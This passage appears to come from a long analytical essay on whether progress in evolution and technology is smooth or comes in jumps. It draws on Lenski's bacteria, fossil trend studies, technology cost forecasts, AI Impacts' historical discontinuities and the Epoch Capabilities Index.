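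Some of the smoothness also comes from averaging over populations. The nine populations together gained 2.4 percent in fitness in one stretch of 10,000 generations and 2.7 percent in the next, but one of them gained 0.9 percent and then 5.2 percent, and another gained 3.5 percent and then 1.9 percent. The populations also reached similar fitness through different mutations. The insertion that Stanek and colleagues identified in one population never appeared in that region of the genome in the other 11, even after 20,000 generations. Starting twelve identical populations is about as close as anyone has come to rerunning evolution, and the fitness gains were much more repeatable than the mutations behind them.

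### The population that changed the rules

One outcome was not repeated across the populations. The medium contains citrate, which the ancestor could not use as food. After more than 30,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to grow on it, but none of the other 11 had by generation 60,000. Zachary Blount, a member of Lenski's group, restarted this population from frozen samples taken at different times. The ability evolved again only in reruns from later samples, which suggests that earlier mutations had made it easier to evolve. A rerun from the beginning would therefore probably not produce it.

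This jump is missing from the recent part of the smooth curve. Lenski and colleagues had to leave out three populations, two because they no longer formed colonies that could be reliably counted and one because it contained a strain that can eat citrate, which makes the standard competition meaningless. The choice is reasonable, since a competition for sugar cannot measure the value of a second food, but the curve therefore covers only populations that the original test could still measure. Choosing a measure in advance keeps researchers from picking whichever one looks smooth, but that measure can miss the largest change in the record.

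### Why large populations adapt steadily

In Lenski's flasks, many lineages with different beneficial mutations spread at once and compete, according to *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution*. The 1996 explanation assumes instead that beneficial mutations are rare enough to spread one at a time. In *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, Desai and Fisher worked out how fast a population evolves when lineages compete this way.

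Take a population of $N$ individuals that reproduce without sex. Each has a chance $U$ per generation of a beneficial mutation, and every such mutation adds $s$ to its growth rate. A new mutant is a single cell that could easily die out by bad luck, and it survives this early danger with a probability of about $s$. If the population is small, a successful mutation therefore appears every $1/(NUs)$ generations and spreads before the next one arrives. Average fitness rises at a speed of

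$$v=NUs^2.$$

This formula holds when $NU$ is much smaller than $1/\ln(Ns)$. In a larger population, the next successful mutation arrives before the previous one has finished spreading. The population then contains groups with different numbers of mutations, and the distribution moves toward higher fitness like a traveling wave. Only mutations near the front matter in the long run, because without sex a mutation in a group that is falling behind disappears with the group.

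Suppose that the leading group is $q$ mutations ahead of the average when it becomes established. It then grows by a factor of about $e^{(q-1)s}$ each generation, and once it is large enough, one of its members is likely to start the next group. This takes about

$$\tau=\frac{\ln(s/U)}{(q-1)s}$$

generations. Meanwhile the average catches up by one mutation every $\tau$ generations, so the group's growth slows step by step until it has become the bulk of the population. For it to grow from about $1/s$ cells to $N$ in that time, $q$ must be about $2\ln(Ns)/\ln(s/U)$. Since fitness rises by $s$ every $\tau$ generations,

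$$v=\frac{s}{\tau}\approx s^2\,\frac{2\ln(Ns)-\ln(s/U)}{\ln^2(s/U)}.$$

Population size now appears only inside a logarithm. The table uses $s=0.01$ and $U=0.00001$, and its last column shows how many steps there would be if every successful mutation could spread without competition.

| Population | Steps per 10,000 generations | Steps without competition |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 million | 34 | 10,000 |
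| 1 billion | 53 | 1 million |

The largest population loses nearly all of its beneficial mutations, but it advances at more regular intervals. In the population of 1,000, the wait for the next step varies by as much as its average length. In the population of 10 million, the wait varies by only about 18 percent of its average, because the leading group keeps growing until a successor is almost certain to appear.

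Accidents are smoothed out differently here than in a gas. Every molecule in a gas contributes to the total, but most of the accidents in an evolving population are redundant, so the population loses little when any one of them fails to happen. This is closer to Kurzweil's remark about twenty candidates to replace the shrinking transistor. The redundancy also means that extra effort adds very little. Increasing the population from 10 million individuals to a billion speeds up evolution by only 57 percent.

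The theory makes strong assumptions: every beneficial mutation has the same effect, harmful mutations don't matter, $U$ is much smaller than $s$, and benefits add up without interacting. It also assumes that the supply of improvements never runs out, so the growth rate rises linearly over time. In the experiment, the growth rate rises more slowly than linearly. Wiser and colleagues reproduced the power law by including the fact that a given mutation helps a fit strain less than an unfit one. Neither version of the theory gives exponential growth in fitness.

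Progress follows a different pattern when beneficial mutations are scarce. *The Properties of Adaptive Walks in Evolving Populations of Fungus* followed 118 populations as they regained the fitness they had lost to a resistance mutation. The populations needed one to three steps to recover, and most of the improvement came from the first few.

### Most fossil lineages have no steady direction

Fossils cover far longer periods, in changing environments. Hunt (2007), in *The relative importance of directional change, random walks, and stasis*, applied the model comparison described earlier to 251 series of measurements from 53 lineages, including mollusks, mammals and several kinds of plankton, with between 6 and 114 samples in each series (these counts are from his slides for the Paleontological Society). Directional change was the best model for only 5 percent of the series, a random walk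 without direction for 49 percent, and stasis for 46 percent.

Hunt, Hopkins and Lidgard (2015), in *Simple versus complex models of trait evolution and stasis*, extended the comparison to 709 series and included models that allowed for jumps and for changes of rule partway through. Directional change fit best in 9 percent of the series and stasis in 38 percent, while random walks and the more complicated models fit best in the rest. Paleontologists had called one case, in the plankton *Globorotalia*, "punctuated gradualism", but Hunt found that the best model had two periods of stasis separated by a period of faster change in no particular direction.

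The price of computing would clearly belong to the small group with a directional trend. A typical trait in a typical species is therefore a poor model for it, whether evolution is smooth or moves in jumps. Hunt and colleagues suggest why such trends are rare. When they simulated a trait that followed the changing temperature, each model fit best about as often as it does for real fossils. Species adapt to conditions that wander, whereas the demand for cheaper computing is steady.

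The exact percentages are less certain. If the average step is a third of the steps' standard deviation, it takes about 36 steps for the trend to reach twice its standard error, so weak trends are easy to miss in short series. But paleontologists tend to collect series that seem to show something interesting, which would make trends look more common than they are. *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data* shows that Hunt's method can either over- or underestimate directional change when measurement errors are realistic. The time between neighboring samples also varies, from less than a thousand years to more than half a million where there is a gap in the rock.

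### Bursts over millions of years

*The million-year wait for macroevolutionary bursts* (Uyeda, Hansen and colleagues, 2011) combined more than 8,000 measurements of changes in body size, from historical records to comparisons between species that split hundreds of millions of years ago. Over short intervals, size fluctuates within bounds and the changes don't accumulate. Over intervals of 1 to 360 million years, species' sizes diverge more and more. The model that fitted best combined bounded fluctuations with rare, large bursts. Uyeda and colleagues tentatively explain the bursts as permanent moves into new ways of life. In Why Evolution Is True's *want evolutionary change wait a million years* (2011), Coyne was not convinced by this explanation and wanted to see whether traits other than body size behave the same way.

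Another team tested for bursts in 66 groups of vertebrates with almost 10,000 species between them. *The sudden sprints of evolution*, in TheScienceBreaker, reports that models with rapid pulses fitted best in about a third of the groups, with pulses roughly once every 10 million years.

These results are compatible with Hunt's. Fossil series usually cover between 100,000 and a million years. If a lineage has one burst every 10 million years on average, a million-year series has a 10 percent chance of containing one, so 90 percent of such series will show only stasis or wandering. At the same rate, 10,000 independent lineages would have about 1,000 bursts every million years, and that total would vary by only about 3 percent. The average rate of change across all vertebrates could then look steady even if nearly all the change came from bursts.

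Averaging across lineages does not smooth a record that only one lineage holds at a time. *Two-phase increase in the maximum size of life over 3.5 billion years* (Payne, Boyer and colleagues, 2009) compiles the sizes of the largest known fossils from each geological era or period. The volume of the largest organism has increased by about 16 powers of ten. About 75 percent of that increase, on a log scale, came in two episodes that together cover 20 percent of the 3.5 billion years. The first, about 1.9 billion years ago, followed the evolution of complex cells with a nucleus. The second, from 600 to 450 million years ago, came after such cells had formed multicellular bodies.

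Maximum size changed little during the billion years between the two episodes. During the second episode, it doubled about every 7.5 million years. Since then, the largest animals have grown by a factor of about 30, or one doubling every 90 million years. Payne and colleagues note that random changes from a small starting size would have produced fast growth at first and then a steady slowdown, so they reject randomness as the whole explanation. An earlier figure by the biologist John Tyler Bonner showed a gradual rise over the same 3.5 billion years, but its points did not correspond to particular fossils and its time axis was not to scale.

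Both episodes coincide with increases in atmospheric oxygen. The oldest definite fossil of a multicellular organism with complex cells, a red alga, is about 600 million years older than the second episode, so the ability to build large bodies may have existed long before there was enough oxygen to support them. Oxygen would then have been a bottleneck of the kind discussed under the averaging view.

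The first jump is less certain than the second. It depends on a coiled fossil called *Grypania*, and some researchers think the oldest specimens are tangles of microbes. If they are right, the jump could have happened as late as 1.6 billion years ago, though it would be about as large. The data also give only the maximum size in each period for each major type of organism, so a "jump" could have taken tens of millions of years. *Hierarchical complexity and the size limits of life* later put the total increase in size at 18 powers of ten and linked much of it to the same two innovations. Natural selection has not always favored larger size, so by Christiano's principle jumps in size should be common.

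### Bursts when lineages split

Eldredge and Gould had made a more specific claim, that change is concentrated at the moments when one species becomes two. Mark Pagel, Chris Venditti and Andrew Meade proposed a way to test it in 2006 with the DNA of living species. Suppose that a lineage changes at a steady rate $g$ and also changes by an extra amount $b$ each time it splits. After time $t$ and $n$ splits, the total change is

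$$x=gt+bn.$$

All living species have had the same time to evolve since their common ancestor, so if $b$ is zero, species whose ancestors split more often should have changed no more than the others. If $b$ is positive, $n$ rises in a straight line with $x$.

However, we see more of the changes in a well-populated part of a family tree. When the same position in the DNA changes twice, the second change hides the first unless another branch happens to separate them. More branches therefore mean more visible change, even if evolution is entirely gradual. *Molecular evolution of cyclin proteins in animals and fungi* describes how the test accounts for this by fitting $n=\alpha+\beta x^\delta$. Bursts give a $\delta$ near 1, while the artifact bends the line and gives a $\delta$ above 1. The earlier estimate that 22 percent of differences in DNA arose in bursts comes from this work.

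That test needs a tree that has already been estimated. *Evolution is coupled with branching across many granularities of life* (Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues, 2025) estimates the tree and the bursts together. It also allows for bursts at splits that are invisible today because only one branch survived. For cephalopods, the group that includes squid and octopuses, the analysis used 153 traits in 27 living and 52 fossil species. An average of 6.9 traits changed at each split, whereas gradual evolution would have changed 1.7 in 500 million years. Bursts accounted for 99 percent of the change in cephalopods, 27 percent in a family of ancient proteins and 24 percent in the vocabulary of Indo-European languages.

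The cephalopod figure is probably too high. As Douglas and colleagues acknowledge, some traits depend on each other, such as whether an animal has a shell and what shape the shell is. A single event can alter several of these traits, and the model counts each change separately. The model also assigned a large burst to the lineage of the living nautilus, which looks the same as its fossil ancestor. When Douglas and colleagues ran the method on 11 standard sets of DNA data, the results supported bursts in five, went against them in three and were unclear in three. In the five that supported bursts, 9 to 66 percent of the change came in bursts.

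Hunt got an even less definite answer from *Poseidonamicus*, a genus of small deep-sea crustaceans with an unusually good fossil record. Nearly all the change seemed to come at splits for one measure of shape, nearly none for another, and about half for body size. For most traits, though, the margins of error ran from almost nothing to almost 100 percent. Pagel has since argued for a more gradual picture as well. In *General statistical model shows that macroevolutionary patterns and processes are consistent with Darwinian gradualism* (2022), Pagel, O'Donovan and Meade find that random walks with a bias in one direction can explain apparently abrupt shifts in mammals. Bursts at branching do happen, but nobody can yet say in general what share of change they account for. Like the family trees of cornets, these data count changes without showing whether any was an improvement.

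### Brain size in human ancestors

Human brain size is one of the few traits that show a long trend. Over about three million years, brain volume in our ancestors and their relatives roughly tripled, from around 450 to 1,350 cubic centimeters. Andrew Du and colleagues (2018) found that the overall record fits a gradual increase, most of it within lineages, and Thomas Püschel and colleagues (2024) also traced the growth mainly to change within species. If they are right, the human brain grew large without an evolutionary jump.

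Whether the growth looks steady depends on the time scale. *Through Time and Across Traits* explains that a weak but persistent push looks like noise in closely spaced samples and like a trend in widely spaced ones. If a generation lasts 25 years, a tripling of brain size in three million years is an average gain of about 0.0009 percent per generation. If random changes of 0.1 percent per generation were added to this, brains would end up smaller after 39 percent of 25,000-year intervals and 18 percent of 250,000-year intervals, but in fewer than one in a thousand reruns of the whole three million years. Short bursts of selection separated by pauses could produce the same record, since fossils are too sparse to distinguish them from a steady push.

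Brain volume is also an indirect measure of ability, because it partly depends on body size and doesn't reflect how the brain is organized. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours. Our species has had brains of about their present size for at least 200,000 years, and nearly all of its technology is far more recent. The fossils therefore weaken the idea that the human brain appeared suddenly, but they don't settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano over how much difference a small change in brain design can make.

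### Claims of exponential growth in life itself

A few researchers have claimed that life as a whole follows an exponential. The best known is Alexei Sharov, who later developed the idea with Richard Gordon. Sharov (2006), in *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life*, plotted the largest genomes that had evolved by different dates and extended the line back to the first organisms. The line starts about 10 billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth, so Sharov concluded that life probably came from elsewhere. Eugene Koonin, who reviewed the paper and did not object to that hypothesis, wrote that the method did not support such an early date.

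The early date depends entirely on a constant growth rate. Fossils go back about 3.5 billion years, so nearly two-thirds of Sharov's line covers a period for which there is no evidence. If life instead began on Earth 4.5 billion years ago, genomes would have had to grow about 6.5 times as fast in the first billion years as they have since. Such a slowdown would not be strange, because the evolution of Lenski's bacteria slowed by a factor of about 60 within 60,000 generations.

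The paleontologist Dale Russell made a similar claim in the 1980s about the largest brains relative to body size. Such a curve connects a handful of record holders from different branches of the evolutionary tree, and it has some of the same weaknesses as Kurzweil's milestones. Payne and colleagues also looked at record holders but chose them by a fixed rule, and their curve rose in two jumps.

One exponential in biology has better support. Pagel and colleagues counted the shifts in the direction of evolution since the common ancestor of mammals, and the running total rises almost exactly exponentially. It does so because the number of lineages in the tree also rises exponentially, while each lineage contributes shifts at a constant rate, about one for every eight lineages. Most of the search models work the same way.

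Even the growth in the number of lineages comes partly from how people build such trees. A tree of living mammals leaves out most of the lineages that went extinct, and it must narrow to a single ancestor at its base. The tree would widen toward the present even if the true number of mammal species had stayed constant.

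## What records of technologies show

Records of technologies are much shorter than the fossil record but more detailed, and they often track something people were trying to improve. Different records seem at first to conflict, because yearly costs follow fairly steady trends while performance records and product specifications improve in bursts with long waits between them.

### Yearly costs

Farmer and Lafond started with cost data for 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. These range from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene, beer and milk. From each of many past dates, they used the previous five yearly changes in cost to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

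Forecast errors grew with the horizon about as fast as a random walk with drift implies, so there was no sign of very long runs of good or bad years. Forecasts also improved when they used more past data, up to 16 years of it. This suggests that growth rates were fairly stable, because old data would have been misleading if the rates had kept changing. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress was slightly slower than predicted.

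The squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond can match them only by assuming a correlation of about 0.45 between successive years. But the correlation within individual records averages only about 0.25, which yearly averaging alone would create. The data contain several clear breaks in trend, which may explain some of the difference.

Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails, but their test would miss moderate jumps. The noise estimate behind each scaled error comes from only five yearly changes, so it is sometimes far too low by chance. Even if every shock were normally distributed, one scaled error in 100 would exceed 4.6 and one in 1,000 would exceed 8.6. If the noise were known exactly, those thresholds would be 2.6 and 3.3. Jumps as large as those in Process B would still stand out.

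Faster technologies also had noisier costs. If $\mu$ is the average yearly fall in log cost and $K$ is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, the fitted line is

$$K=0.02+0.76\,\mu.$$

A technology that improves by 0.10 a year therefore has noise of about 0.10, which makes its ratio of noise to average gain about 1. That ratio was 0.2 for Process A and 3 for Process B, so a typical real technology lies between them. The last column below shows how many independent improvements a year would produce each ratio, according to the formula from the averaging view.

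| Technology | Average yearly gain | Noise | Ratio | Implied improvements a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.6 | 7 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.8 | 3 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 1 |

The true numbers must be higher, because shortages and changing profit margins also move prices. Still, these estimates are far below the dozens of improvements a year that Kurzweil's forecasts would need. If accidents average out in these technologies, they do so over decades rather than within a year.

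The relation between speed and noise hints at why some technologies improve faster. If faster technologies had more improvements of the same size, noise would rise with the square root of the growth rate. If they had the same number of improvements but larger ones, noise would rise in proportion to the growth rate. Farmer and Lafond's fit on logarithmic scales has an exponent of 0.72, between the 0.5 and 1 that these two cases predict. This exponent is probably too high, because their selection rule removed slow technologies with noisy costs. American corn and gas pipelines, which they dropped, are four to five times as noisy as the fitted line predicts. The rule cannot explain the absence of fast technologies with very little noise, since any such technology would easily have passed it.

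### The technologies without a clear trend

The 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped include corn, cane sugar, crude oil, gasoline, Brazilian ethanol, gas-fired power, gas ranges and four industrial chemicals or metals. Only crude oil and nuclear electricity became more expensive on average. In the American data, the cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 14% a year (0.13 in log terms).

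Some of the other 11 may well have improved. For example, the pipeline record has only 14 years of noisy data, so costs would have had to fall about 5 percent a year to pass the test. Other products seem to have no trend. After adjusting for inflation, the price of coal has stayed within a factor of about three over 150 years and ended close to its 1890 level. Farmer and Lafond also mention more than a hundred minerals whose prices all changed less than tenfold over a century.

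Mining has had plenty of inventions in that time, so these cases do not fit well with the idea that many accidental inventions are enough to produce exponential progress. Presumably the inventions lowered costs, and the need to mine deeper or poorer deposits raised them again. Having many accidental inventions might make the net trend steadier, but it does not determine how fast costs rise or fall.

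Dropping these technologies also gives the forecasts the benefit of hindsight, because a forecaster in 1970 could not have known which products would show a clear improvement by the end of their records. The hindcasts therefore show how predictable progress is in technologies that keep improving, and are weaker evidence about a technology picked at random.

### Later tests of the cost trends

*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews the decade of forecasting models that followed this work. One of the original forecasts can now be checked. A solar module cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and a decline of about 10% a year implied a cost of about $0.30 by 2023, with a typical error of a factor of two. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the 2023 cost at $0.26 in 2020 dollars, which is slightly less in 2013 dollars and well within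 that error.

Their own study collects about 20,000 data points on solar power in 65 countries and onshore wind in 68. Since 1990, the cost of solar modules and the other costs of building a solar plant have both fallen by about 12 percent a year. The cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4 percent a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. If turbines now account for half the total cost of a wind farm, the total falls by 2 percent a year. After 30 more years at the same rates, turbines would account for 23 percent of the total, which would be falling by 0.9 percent a year.

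Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect wind power to level off near $35 per megawatt-hour and solar to fall to about $8 by 2050. One part of a product can follow a perfect exponential for decades even if the whole product does not. As in McNerney and colleagues' model, the part that improves most slowly eventually determines how fast the whole product improves.

They also found that national installation costs tend to return toward the world average over about five to seven years. This resembles steering, but countries could produce the same pattern without a plan by copying cheaper methods from each other.

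The solar forecast assumes that growth in deployment won't slow much, but it will have to, because at current rates solar and wind would supply all useful energy by around 2036. Under plausible slower growth, and if costs depend on cumulative production rather than time, solar would cost $12 to $15 in 2050 instead of $8. The slowdown in deployment may itself be predictable. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) compared how 120 mature technologies spread, from canals to mobile phones, and found S-curves of very similar shape. Their forecasts were typically accurate to within a factor of two, even when made decades ahead, with a technology at only 5 percent of its final use. That is much more accurate than Modis's estimates of ceilings, but the forecasts cover how widely people use a technology, not how good or cheap it gets.

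### Records in 6.8 million attempts

Cost data show little of the search behind each improvement. Yin and Wang studied that search directly, using 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine domains: superconductors, protein structures, AI benchmarks, biomedical prediction, two data science platforms, programming contests, Formula 1 racing, and laboratory experiments in which people took turns improving a wheel. Kaggle, one of the data science platforms, accounts for 85 percent of the attempts, but the same patterns appear in all nine domains.

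Most attempts fall within a few long waits between records. The probability of waiting exactly $w$ more attempts for the next record falls roughly as a power of $w$, with an exponent between 2 and 3. The probability of waiting longer than $w$ therefore has a tail exponent between 1 and 2, a range in which the average wait converges slowly. The number of records in $n$ attempts grows faster than $\ln n$ but slower than $n$.

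More surprisingly, Yin and Wang find that the variance in the number of records across tasks grows roughly as the square of the mean. If records were independent, the variance could not exceed the mean, so counts would typically fall within 10 percent of an average of 100 records and within 1 percent of an average of 10,000. Under the observed pattern, if tasks differ by 50 percent when they average 100 records, they still differ by about 50 percent when they average 10,000, so more attempts do not make a task's progress more predictable.

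They conclude that bursts lead to further bursts. But differences in difficulty, which can make waiting times look clustered, could produce this pattern too. Suppose that records within each task are independent and that tasks differ in their average rate by a fraction $c$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(S)=\bar S+c^2\bar S^2,$$

where $S$ is the number of records and $\bar S$ is its mean across tasks. The second term dominates when there are many records, although no record affects any other. Whatever the cause, the spread concerns single tasks. The total over 2,067 independent tasks, the number from Kaggle, would be about 45 times steadier than one of them.

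### Fresh starts and refinements

Yin and Wang explain their results with a model in which each design has many components, and its performance is a weighted sum of their scores. Each attempt is either a fresh start, which draws new random scores for every component, or a refinement, which redraws the score of one component in the best design so far. Once a refinement succeeds, the search moves on to the next component.

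Each component follows the record rule from Kortum's kind of search. If people have tried a component $Q$ times, the chance that none of the next $w$ tries beats the best is $Q/(Q+w)$. The same rule applies to fresh starts, with all $n$ past attempts in place of $Q$. The chance of waiting at least $w$ more attempts for a record of either kind is therefore about

$$P(W\ge w)\approx\frac{n}{n+w}\times\frac{Q}{Q+w}.$$

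Suppose there have been 10,000 attempts, 50 of them since the last record. The chance that the next record takes at least 50 more attempts is about one half, and the chance that it takes at least 500 more is about 9 percent. If 500 attempts had passed without a record, the chance of waiting at least another 500 would be nearly one half. A long wait is a sign that the current component has become hard to improve. A success moves the search to a new component, where the next success is easier, so records come in clusters.

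In the long run, the number of records after $n$ attempts grows as $n/\ln n$ for any mix of fresh starts and refinements that includes some refinements. The relative spread shrinks very slowly in the model. It falls by a factor of 1.7 between 100 and a million attempts, whereas the same increase in the number of records would reduce it by a factor of 58 if the records were independent.

Yin and Wang also tested two predictions. In one series of 19 programming contests, the later contests kept solutions secret for the first two days and then published them. Open periods produced about 2.3 times as many records as closed periods of the same length, even though the closed periods came first, when records are usually easier to set. In contests where solutions stayed secret throughout, the current record holder kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's chances fell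 roughly as $1/n$. Both results show that building on the best design matters, as the pole vault records suggested. Differences in difficulty between contests cannot explain either result so easily.

The model does not cover exponential growth. Its component scores lie between 0 and 1, so performance has a ceiling, and its main results concern when records happen, not how large they are. A field could have heavily clustered records and still improve smoothly if most of them were tiny.

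### Specifications of electronic components

M'Hamdi and Jeong measured the size of advances in product specifications, such as the clock speed of memory chips, using about 1.74 million listings from two distributors. In 29 hand-picked specifications, they found 63 episodes of substantial advance, of which 49 (77.8 percent) lasted a single year. In 73 three-year windows, the first year accounted for an average of 79.3 percent of the log gain.

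Ordinary noise could produce much of the pattern behind both figures, so they are weaker evidence of jumps than they appear. Because every window begins with an advance, the earlier example of normally distributed gains scored about 60 percent on this test. With half the average gain, it would score about 75 percent.

We should also expect single-year episodes if advances are rare. In a wider set of 204 specifications, advances occurred in 11 percent of the years. If each year had an independent 11 percent chance of an advance, 89 percent of episodes would last one year. The actual share is lower, though the 29 specifications may have advanced more often than the rest. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that they have not compared their data with models of smooth progress or rare events.

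M'Hamdi and Jeong's data offer only weak support for the clustering of advances that Yin and Wang describe. The odds of an advance fell by about 9 percent with each year since the last one, but this pattern was no longer distinguishable from chance once M'Hamdi and Jeong allowed the overall rate to vary between eight-year blocks. Advances were also hard to predict. Adding 20 measures of competition and product mix to a specification's own history made the forecasts less accurate in 15 of 19 years.

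A jump at the frontier may hardly affect what most people buy. In the typical specification, only 1.46 percent of products came within 25 percent of the best level so far. Buyers may not need the best component, or may not want to redesign a product around it.

### The search for historical jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) approached the question from the other end. The research group wanted to know how abruptly AI might advance, so it looked for the largest jumps in the history of technology. It measures a jump in years of past progress. Suppose a technology had been gaining 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in 5 years, which counts as a discontinuity of 95 years. For an exponential trend with a log gain of $r$ a year, the size is

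$$D=\frac{\ln y_{\text{new}}-\ln y_{\text{last}}}{r}-\Delta t,$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time since the last data point. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calls a jump substantial at 10 years and large at 100. It is also robust if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend.

Across 38 trends, the group found 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large. The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, ten of which caused a discontinuity that was large and robust.

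| Event | Measure | Years of past progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
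| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon's crossing | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Maximum temperature | 140 |

This measure makes jumps easy to find in slow trends and almost impossible to find in fast ones. If a technology improves by 0.1 percent a year, a sudden gain of 11 percent equals more than a century of progress. At Nordhaus's rate for computing, a jump equal to a century of progress would have to be more than $10^{19}$-fold. We can therefore learn very little from the absence of large discontinuities in computing.

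The size of a jump also depends on the curve the researchers extend. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, which fits the earlier growth in warships better. The ship was also a commercial failure and never filled its holds.

Several jumps came when a technology passed a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that airplanes had been getting faster for years, but could not cross the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. The Wright brothers' first airplane was already about as fast as the record ocean liner of 1909. By 1919, when airplanes had the range, they could cross about four times as fast as the best ships. Someone tracking both speed and range could have predicted the jump. Missiles are similar, because anything that coasts most of the way across an ocean has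 to be extremely fast. Four of the ten events involve crossing the Atlantic.

The group found no jump from penicillin in American syphilis deaths, and no jumps in the performance of particle accelerators or the capacity of transatlantic cables. Trends in product features, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for other trends. Jumps were also more common in features that were not the main point of an activity than in measures of overall performance. This fits Christiano's principle, though Grace lists the effect of direct effort on jumps as an open question.

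Jumps often marked the start of faster growth. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of these at least one change coincided with a jump. Some of this overlap comes from the method, which compares the first points of a faster trend with the old rate and so can count them as jumps.

### How common such jumps are

AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in 32 percent of its trends, but it had selected for them. It collected about ninety suggestions from friends, readers and people responding to a bounty, then chose measures that seemed likely to contain jumps. It describes the result as a loose upper bound. Even in these trends, large, robust jumps accounted for an average of only 16 percent of progress on a log scale.

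The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He read briefly about each and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the 50 technologies, or 24 percent, had jumps that seemed big. He used the 32 percent figure from AI Impacts to guess that about a third of those 12 would count as large and robust. That leaves 4 of the 50, or 8 percent, which he rounded up to roughly 10 percent.

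An AI Impacts investigator replied that the 32 percent applies only to candidates that had already passed earlier checks. Of eight technologies that both projects examined, AI Impacts had found large, robust discontinuities in three. By that comparison, an estimate of a third may be too low. But categories such as robotics contain many technologies, and a jump in any of them counts for the whole category, so the rate for a single technology should be lower. Sempere answered that eight cases are too few to settle the question.

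Another critic objected to the whole distinction, arguing that with enough hindsight researchers can find a smooth curve behind almost anything, and that what matters is whether the people affected had time to react. This is a fair point about consequences, but it does not help explain why the curves are smooth.

Sempere also estimated that a technology that jumps at some point has about a 1 percent chance of doing so each year. He based this on an average wait of 88 years, counted from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. The average leaves out technologies that have not jumped yet, so the chance for a new technology must be lower.

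### Why the findings differ

Process B, which makes all its progress in jumps about ten years apart, shows how much depends on what each study counts.

| Study | What it counts | What it would find in Process B |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer and Lafond | Yearly changes in cost | A few enormous forecast errors, after excluding over half of all 15-year records |
| Yin and Wang | Attempts between records | Long waits, but no clustering |
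| M'Hamdi and Jeong | Years with a large gain in a specification | Single-year episodes 90 percent of the time |
| AI Impacts | Years of past progress in one step | Usually no discontinuity |

The last result follows from the formula for $D$. A jump in B equals ten years of average progress, but it comes on average ten years after the previous jump, and the formula subtracts that wait. A technology can therefore be completely punctuated and still contain no discontinuity in this sense.

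Sempere counts the transistor as a big discontinuity because it replaced the vacuum tube and because a later type could be made much smaller than earlier ones. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of transistors has one of the steadiest trends, given how fast it fell. They can both be right, since the cost record begins once transistors are on sale and mostly reflects years of refinement.

Superconductors present the opposite problem, a sudden jump that a count of records can miss. The highest known superconducting temperature rose from 4 kelvin in 1911 to about 30 in 1986, then to about 125 by 1988. The last two years account for 42 percent of the logarithmic increase over the 77-year period, which makes the change punctuated. Yin and Wang sort superconductors into 33 chemical families and count records within each, so the jump from the old materials to a new family would not count as a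 record.

Unlike records, costs are also averages over many parts, factories and sellers, and most products are far behind the frontier. A technology with typical noise in Farmer and Lafond's data would end 30 years within about 25 percent of its expected log gain, compared with 4 percent for Process A and 55 percent for Process B. That much variation still allows a useful forecast and is consistent with bursts in the underlying work. None of these datasets tracks all three of the attempts, the best design and the average price for the same technology, so they cannot show directly how bursts of invention lead to a steady fall in cost.

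## What recent AI progress shows

Records of AI progress fill part of that gap. The same models have scores on a broad index, on single benchmarks and on individual problems, and researchers have analyzed the separate parts of some of the methods used to build those models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one score per model. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since then. Models without this kind of reasoning improved by 6 points a year.

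Twelve releases raised the record from 136.6 in September 2024 to 162.5 in June 2026. The largest step accounted for 23 percent of the gain and the three largest for 46 percent, whereas three of twelve equal steps would have accounted for 25 percent. The rise looks much more even over six-month periods, at 6.0 points in the first, 7.3 in the second and 8.6 in the third. Some of the unevenness between releases is probably measurement error, since a typical step is about 2 points and the 90 percent range for a single score spans about 5.

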